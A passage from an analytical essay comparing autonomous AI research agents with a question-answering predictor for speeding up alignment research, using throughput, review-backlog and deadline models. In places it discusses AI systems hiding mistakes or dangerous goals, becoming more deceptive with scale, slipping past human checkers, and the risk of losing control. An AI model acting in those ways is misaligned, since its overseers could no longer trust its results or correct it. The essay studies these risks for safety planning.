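where $C$ is computing power for experiments and $L$ is labour, both relative to their present level. The table shows what happens to $F$ if labour grows and computing power doesn't:

| $\sigma$ | Ten times the labour | 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1x | 1x |
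| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 30x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | about 300x |

If research effort translated directly into progress, the researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 times would imply a $\sigma$ between about 0.5 and 0.95.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, and the estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58.

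But their largest models also grew. If researchers learn mainly from experiments nearly as big as those models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than pay. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

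The data can't show which estimate is better. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect $\sigma$, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot over time.

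Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests companies could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think this figure has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists experiments among several possible bottlenecks but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming,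 so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the role of computing power for experiments to future research.

So if agents supply ten times the labour of a person with a predictor, and both have the same hardware, the agents could be anywhere from no faster to 4.6 times as fast. A predictor may also be worth more than the small amount of labour it adds. Whitfill and Wu explain that labour could replace computing power if researchers design and select their experiments more carefully, which a predictor is supposed to help them do. If it cuts the number of experiments a team needs to a third, it has the same effect as tripling the team's hardware.

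### Do alignment experiments need less hardware?

Many alignment experiments are small. The agents of Chen and colleagues trained each model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and each training run in the April study took under two hours. One researcher Forethought describes said that fine-tuning uses little computing power and is limited more by a shortage of talent. Most attempts to train away faults such as sycophancy rely on fine-tuning, so cheap labour should speed them up more than it speeds up large pretraining experiments.

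The table shows how the agents' lead depends on the size of each experiment. It compares one person, who starts 20 experiments a week, with five agents, which can complete 560 (the 28-fold lead given earlier). Each side has five GPUs, or 840 GPU-hours a week.

| GPU-hours per experiment | Most the hardware can run in a week | Person | Agents | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,680 | 20 | 560 | 28x |
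| 6 | 140 | 20 | 140 | 7x |
| 24 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 1.8x |
| 65 | 13 | 13 | 13 | none |

The last row uses the average experiment size in Wang and colleagues' records of language-model research. At that size, one person can keep all five GPUs busy, so only choosing better experiments would make either side faster. The agents' owners could restore the agents' lead by buying more GPUs.

Alignment researchers may also need larger models. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these approaches might work on more capable ones. An agent that tests such an approach on a small model could quickly but wrongly reject it.

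More hardware helps less when a single experiment takes a long time. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only during agent runs that last days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. They warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability" because feedback on capability is easier to get.

For example, suppose a model tries to hide a mistake in 2% of three-day tasks. A test needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of catching this at least once, because $1 - 0.98^{149} \approx 0.95$. With 50 machines, that takes three rounds of three days, or nine days. If a team tries ten training methods, each based on the result of the last, the tests alone take 90 days.

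Testing ten methods one after another, at nine days each, takes 90 days. An agent that needs an hour between tests adds less than half a day to that. A person with a predictor needs two hours per test, and often has to wait until the next morning or Monday. If they lose a day per test, they finish in 100 days, so the agent is only 1.1 times as fast. If the predictor ruled out two of the ten methods, the person would finish before an agent that tested all ten. With 149 machines, each test would take three days instead of nine, but adding more machines could not shorten it further.

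Researchers could get around this limit by finding a short test that predicts how a model will behave over days. For instance, they might start each run just before failures tend to occur. Agents could help build such tests, but they would first need enough long runs to confirm that the short version works.

### When results arrive faster than people can check them

A result adds to throughput only if it is sound, and people can check only a limited number of results a week. Suppose five agents complete 560 experiments a week and one in ten produces a result that somebody should check. If each of these 56 checks takes two hours, one reviewer gets through 20 in a 40-hour week, so the backlog grows by 36 every week.

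After ten weeks, 360 results are waiting, and a new one has to wait 18 weeks for its turn. In general, if $a$ results arrive each week and the reviewer can check $c$, then after $t$ weeks

$$\text{backlog} = (a-c)\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{wait} = \frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}$$

as long as $a$ is larger than $c$. Adding five more agents doubles $a$ to 112, but the reviewer still checks 20.

The reviewer could keep up by spending 43 minutes on each result. Suppose 30% of the results are wrong, and a two-hour check catches 90% of the errors but a 43-minute check only half. With two-hour checks, the reviewer accepts 14 sound results and 0.6 wrong ones a week. With 43-minute checks, the reviewer accepts 39 sound results and 8.4 wrong ones, but the researchers can't tell which to rely on. If a conclusion depends on five accepted results, the chance that all five are sound is 81% with two-hour checks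 and 38% with 43-minute checks.

Good benchmarks can remove most of this queue. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers, which would take one person 13 working weeks to read at 20 minutes each. But benchmarks ranked the methods, so a person could read just the ten winners in under three and a half hours. The agents also had to write each paper before seeing the results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

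Even tests that give a clear pass or fail can miss problems that people would notice. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in one benchmark. METR published this in March 2026, so newer agents may do better.

### Why agents' work can be hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues think the hardest part of alignment research to check is the judgement that connects experiments to a conclusion about safety. Researchers can't put an advanced model in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty on harmless questions, and judge how much they can infer from the results. Later work can correct a bad judgement in most sciences, but an AI developer might release a misaligned system before anyone notices the error, so the judgement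 has to be checked before release.

People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors could take longer to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could tell the model under test what the experiment is for.
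- Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so agreement between them is weak evidence.
- Agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow at all.

The agents' methods were quick to check in the April study, but the problem they worked on had an objective score. Wen and colleagues expect that agents optimising only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

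Giving people less to read could shorten the queue. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could regularly condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed work alone, and its success would show how much had been preserved. Nobody has shown that this works for alignment research. An agent could instead pick out the most important papers for people to read, but then people would have to trust its choice.

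### The person who ran the experiment

A person with a predictor also has to check their results, but they learn much of what they need while doing the work. In the consistency-training project, for example, the model's behaviour diverged in the first attempt at one method. Someone who saw this happen would know to look for it in later runs. A reviewer who received only an agent's final report would have to learn this from the logs.

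Running an experiment also checks the predictor's forecast of its result. Forecasts for experiments that the person skips remain unchecked, so it makes sense to run a few of those experiments anyway.

The next table compares how many checked results each design produces in a week. It assumes that a person who ran an experiment can check the result in a quarter of the time an outside reviewer would need. The quarter is a guess, since nobody has measured this. The person spends two hours on each experiment and, like the agents, gets one result worth checking from every ten experiments. One full-time reviewer checks the agents' results.

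| Time to check an agent's result | Agents' checked results per week | Person's checked results per week | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 56 | 2.0 | 28x |
| 2 hours | 20 | 2.0 | 10x |
| 8 hours | 5 | 1.8 | 2.8x |
| 20 hours | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25x |

The agents keep their full lead when checks are quick, but almost none of it when a check takes half a working week, even though they still run at least 28 times as many experiments.

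The table may favour the person too much. People often overlook their own mistakes, so their important results need a second reader too. The agents' reviewer could also save time by checking only the most promising results, if there is a reliable way to identify them.

### Can AI do the checking?

If AI could judge research as well as people do, human reviewers would no longer limit its speed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by giving models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking for the probability that experienced researchers preferred each one. Predictors are designed to answer this kind of question, so the test is relevant to both designs.

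Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers separately scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. After it, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

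The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models' scores were statistically compatible with guessing. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on proposals that answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

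Judges with these scores would be poor filters for a reviewer's queue. Suppose 5% of proposals are good and the filter must pass 70% of the good ones. By the same conversion as for forecasts of experiments, a judge with 60% accuracy would cut the number of proposals a person reads to find a good one from 20 to about 16, and a judge with 77% accuracy would cut it to about 9.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. It also covers only proposals, and finished results may be easier to judge because they come with data. Models do better at forecasting measured outcomes. For 82% of code changes, for example, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would raise or lower a score. AI might therefore take over checks that depend on a measurement well before it can judge whether the measurement matters.

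The low agreement before discussion suggests that careful human checking is also slow. One expert's quick opinion of a proposal is a poor predictor of what another expert would think. For more reliable judgements, Baig and colleagues needed several researchers, time for them to talk, and the option to discard cases they were still unsure about. A team reviewing agents' work on open-ended questions may need all three.

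Better checking tools would help the agents most. In the earlier example, cutting the time per check from eight hours to two raises the agents' output from 5 checked results a week to 20, while the person's rises only from 1.8 to 2. A predictor could be one of those tools, if a reviewer can ask it how likely each claim in an agent's report is to be true. It might then speed up research more by helping to check agents' work than by helping a person do research without agents.

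## How much does the speed difference matter when time is short?

In a bootstrapping plan, alignment research has a deadline because developers need enough sound results about the next generation of AI before they rely on it. Speed matters most when only one design would meet that deadline. If both would, the slower one may be good enough, and if neither would, people need more time.

### The case for automating alignment research

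In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people may have a huge amount of difficult work to do and very little time to do it. He describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. He worries most that the first loop will accelerate rapidly while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce.

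On this view, alignment research has to be fast relative to capabilities research. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, but alignment researchers, who have only a predictor, work twice as fast. They then do a fifth as much alignment research for each advance in capability as before.

Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A safe superintelligence would meet that description, so a weaker system that meets it should be no harder to build. If people could solve the whole problem by themselves, they could also build the MVP and use it to speed up the rest. Carlsmith thinks building an AI to help makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than finishing the task. He gives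 folding laundry as an example of a task where building an AI first wouldn't be quicker.

This argument supports automation, but only partly supports using agents. Carlsmith thinks AIs that aren't agents might do some kinds of alignment research. People could also keep supervising, for example by reviewing work as it comes out and stepping in only when they find a problem. A predictor in an automatic loop would fit parts of this plan, but if a person had to type every question, the research would still depend on the slow, scarce human labor that worries him.

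*Can we safely automate alignment research?* also considers how people might manage without automation. The problem could turn out to be easy, or dangerous AI could take a long time to arrive, but nobody can choose either. Governments and companies could agree on a long global pause. Researchers could also use AI to develop whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) to get fast human researchers. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these, and he expects most versions of the emulation approach to need a significant slowdown too.

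He doesn't think automation removes the need for a slowdown, either. In his view, rushing through automated research while AI rapidly improves itself would be "extremely dangerous", and extra time would still be extremely valuable. He returns to the subject in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote after joining Anthropic but which gives his own views.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Its results eventually show up in objective measures such as revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment themselves and can get it wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. If that's right, alignment research could become much faster with agents and still fall further behind capabilities research.

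OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. It hopes the system will help solve alignment, but says it can't assume that progress on safety will keep pace with capabilities. It also says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

A system that speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't change the balance between them, but how the company divides the system's time does. Suppose the company spends 10% of its agents' time on alignment and 90% on capabilities. Raising the alignment share to 20% would give 2.25 times as much alignment research per unit of capabilities research. Making all the agents five times as fast would not change that ratio.

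### Why slower help might be worth more

Bengio and colleagues call using agents to build smarter AI "particularly dangerous". They appeal to the precautionary principle, which biologists have applied to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They think people should assess the risk carefully before taking it, because losing control of a superintelligent agent could be catastrophic and nobody knows how likely that is. They would accept a slower tool if it avoided that risk.

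They also expect predictors to become more trustworthy as they grow, because the training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They cite evidence that present AI systems instead become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. If both trends hold, the gap in reliability would be widest in the later generations of a bootstrapping plan, when people depend on the AI most. Nobody has yet tested the prediction about predictors.

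Reliability matters more in a plan with many generations, because one bad handover can spoil the rest. Suppose a plan has six handovers, each with a 95% chance of going well. The chance that all six go well is about 74% ($0.95^6$). At 99% per handover, it is about 94%. Doing the research in half the time doesn't change either figure unless the team uses the saved time for more checks.

### The break-even point

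A simple formula puts speed and reliability on the same scale:

$$U = s\,t\,p$$

where $U$ is usable output, $s$ is speed (results finished per month), $t$ is the time available and $p$ is the fraction of results that are sound. The numbers that follow are stipulated to show how the comparison works, and nobody has measured them. Suppose agents finish results five times as fast as people with a predictor, but only 30% of the agents' results are sound, against 90% for the predictor's users. The agents' advantage is then

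$$\frac{5 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.9} \approx 1.7$$

So the agents' fivefold lead in speed becomes a 1.7-fold lead in sound work. That lead disappears if their sound fraction falls to 18% ($0.9/5$), or if it stays at 30% but they are only three times as fast.

The break-even point depends heavily on the kind of experiment. In the earlier estimates, five agents ran 28 times as many short experiments as one person, while one agent ran only 1.4 times as many six-hour experiments. The number of experiments is only a rough guide to finished results.

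| Agents' lead in speed | Sound fraction at which they break even |
|---|---|
| 28x | 3% |
| 10x | 9% |
| 5x | 18% |
| 3x | 30% |
| 1.4x | 64% |

Agents can be wrong nearly all the time and still make more progress than question-answering predictors if experiments are short and somebody can pick out the good results, but they have to be right most of the time if experiments are long.

Using one figure for the fraction of results that are sound also ignores differences between kinds of research. Carlsmith is much more optimistic about automating work that experiments can check than about automating conceptual work. Suppose a plan needs 80 sound empirical results and 20 sound conceptual ones. Agents attempt 50 results a month, and 60% of their empirical results are sound but only 4% of their conceptual ones. They finish the empirical part in 2.7 months and the conceptual part in another ten,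 for a total of 12.7 months. People with a predictor attempt ten results a month, and 90% are sound in both kinds of research, so they finish first, in 11.1 months.

If the agents do the empirical part while the people do the conceptual part, the whole plan takes 2.7 months. The 90% figure is generous for conceptual work, where experts often disagree for years, but the example shows why it may be a poor choice to use one design for all the research just because it is better for one kind.

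Carlsmith would go further and use automated empirical research to improve conceptual research. Agents could run many experiments on ways to check AI's work, and people could then apply the best methods to arguments that no experiment can settle.

### When a wrong result does harm

The most serious omission from the formula is that it treats an unsound result as merely useless. In alignment research, a wrong result could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe. One way to allow for this is to subtract a penalty for each unsound result:

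$$U = s\,t\,\big[\,p - h\,(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the harm from an unsound result, as a multiple of the benefit from a sound one. At $h = 0$ the wrong results are only wasted effort, and at $h = 1$ each one cancels out a right one. With the same stipulated speeds and sound fractions, usable output per unit of time is:

| Harm from an unsound result ($h$) | Agents | Predictor's users |
|---|---|---|
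| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.18 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| 0.43 | about 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.8 |

The agents lose their advantage before the harm from a wrong result reaches a fifth of the good from a right one. When the ratio of harm to good is above 0.43, the agents do more harm than good overall, and making them faster increases the net harm.

Much of this harm is avoidable, since a wrong result that somebody catches wastes only the time spent on it. The sound fraction should therefore be measured after checking, and careful checks slow the work. Some wrong results also do much more harm than others. If an agent wrongly reports that a training method reduces flattery, the team will probably discover the mistake in its next experiment, but the team may not get to run another experiment if the agent wrongly reports that a model isn't hiding dangerous goals. A team could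 reasonably use agents for the first kind of question and slower methods for the second.

The simple formula also doesn't account for conclusions that combine several results. If each conclusion depends on two results that must both be sound, only 9% of the agents' conclusions hold up ($0.3^2$), compared with 81% for the predictor's users ($0.9^2$). Even though the agents reach conclusions five times as fast, they produce only 0.56 times as many sound ones as the predictor's users. This assumes that errors are independent and nobody catches them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

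The formula also leaves out the harm from being late. If a careful team finishes a year after a competitor has released a dangerous system, its research may no longer help, even if it is excellent. So Carlsmith's argument has force even for someone who shares Bengio's distrust of agents.

### If there are only months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

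Three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, about three to twenty months after they published the forecast. Even with the simplest method, in which they assume that progress continues at its recent pace, they get a date before the end of 2027.

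Most of those methods rely on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain, or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They previously forecast a less than 4% chance of the acceleration they now think has happened, which is a reason to expect more surprises in either direction.

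Suppose a plan needs 100 sound results. People with a predictor finish ten results a month, of which nine are sound, and agents finish 50 a month, of which 15 are sound. The last column is for a predictor that takes two years to build and produces nothing until then.

| Time available | Agents | Predictor that is ready now | Predictor that takes two years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45 | 27 | 0 |
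| 9 months | 135 | 81 | 0 |
| 20 months | 300 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 years | 540 | 324 | 108 |
| 10 years | 1,800 | 1,080 | 864 |

Neither design produces 100 sound results in three months. The agents take 6.7 months and the predictor that is ready now takes 11.1, so if the time available is between those two figures, the plan succeeds only with the agents. With more than 11.1 months, either design is fast enough.

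The more work alignment takes, the wider the range of deadlines that the agents would meet and the predictor's users would miss. If the plan needs 1,000 sound results, the agents finish after 5.6 years and the predictor's users after 9.3. The speed gap therefore matters fairly little if alignment is a small problem, even with a near deadline, but it matters for almost any realistic deadline if the problem is enormous, as Carlsmith thinks it may be.

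These rates are constant, but agents have been getting faster. Suppose their speed doubles every six months for 20 months. More than half of their total output then comes in the last six months. If a pause then freezes their abilities but lets them work for six more months, their total output rises by 77%. A team whose speed never changed would gain 30% from the same six months. So a short delay could raise agents' output by a larger percentage than people's, as long as it comes late and still allows alignment research.

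### How much time a slowdown could buy

Some AI companies now say they want to go more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

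The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers should stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. At the stipulated rates, agents would produce about 41 sound results in 84 days, and people with a predictor would produce about 25.

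The rule does favour alignment research in one way, because it restricts only work on capabilities. For two weeks, Anthropic could use its newest model for alignment but not to build a successor. That helps only if the company has alignment work ready for the model, and it helps research by agents most. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' small experiments, five agents would test about 1,100 training methods in 14 days, while a person who spends two hours on each would test 40.

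Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower transition. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They give no date, so their view doesn't correspond directly to a row of the table.

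If AI is weak at open-ended work, the speed gap matters less for two reasons. AI would be slower to take over AI research, which would give alignment researchers more time. Less of the agents' work on open-ended alignment questions would also be sound, so their advantage over predictors would be smaller.

Even if society changes slowly, the deadline for alignment research could still come early, because a company could train a dangerous model long before most businesses have reorganised around AI. Kapoor and colleagues would answer this partly by pointing to defences other than alignment, especially making society able to withstand failures. Such defences would make a missed deadline less disastrous, and so make speed less important.

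A negotiated pause of several years would change the comparison more than any of this. With enough time, both designs would finish the work, and the quality of the results would matter more than how soon they arrive. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement. Carlsmith says that with an extreme amount of restraint, it would make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would probably be human. He suspects he would still aim for an alignment MVP before a superintelligence, because it is easier to build and very useful. But he worries that people won't achieve a pause that long.

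### The time it takes to build a predictor

Agents have a head start that the simple formula leaves out. AI companies have already spent years developing them, and researchers can use them today. LawZero's Predictor is still unfinished, and if it needs two more years, it won't be ready by any of the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

Let $d$ be the time before the predictor is ready, and $r$ the agents' rate of usable output divided by the rate of the predictor's users. The predictor's users catch up in total output after

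$$t = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. With the original stipulated numbers, $r$ is 1.7, so they never catch up, however long the pause. If only 10% of the agents' results are sound, $r$ falls to 0.56, and a predictor that takes two years to build draws level after four and a half years. If 30% are sound but each unsound result does a quarter as much harm as a sound one does good, $r$ is 0.71 and drawing level takes seven years.

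These times are overestimates if people do useful research while they wait, as they surely would. They could also be underestimates, because a competitive predictor has to match the knowledge of the best models when it appears, and those models keep improving.

One way to avoid the wait is to use an existing language model as a predictor and have it do nothing but answer questions. Models such as Opus 5.5 already forecast many experiments fairly well. But they lack the training that is supposed to make LawZero's system trustworthy, so there is less reason to expect the 90% in the example.

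Agents could also help build the predictor. If they cut its development time from two years to one, it would also catch up in half the time. People would then need to check the agents' code very carefully, because a hidden fault in the predictor could affect every answer they later rely on.
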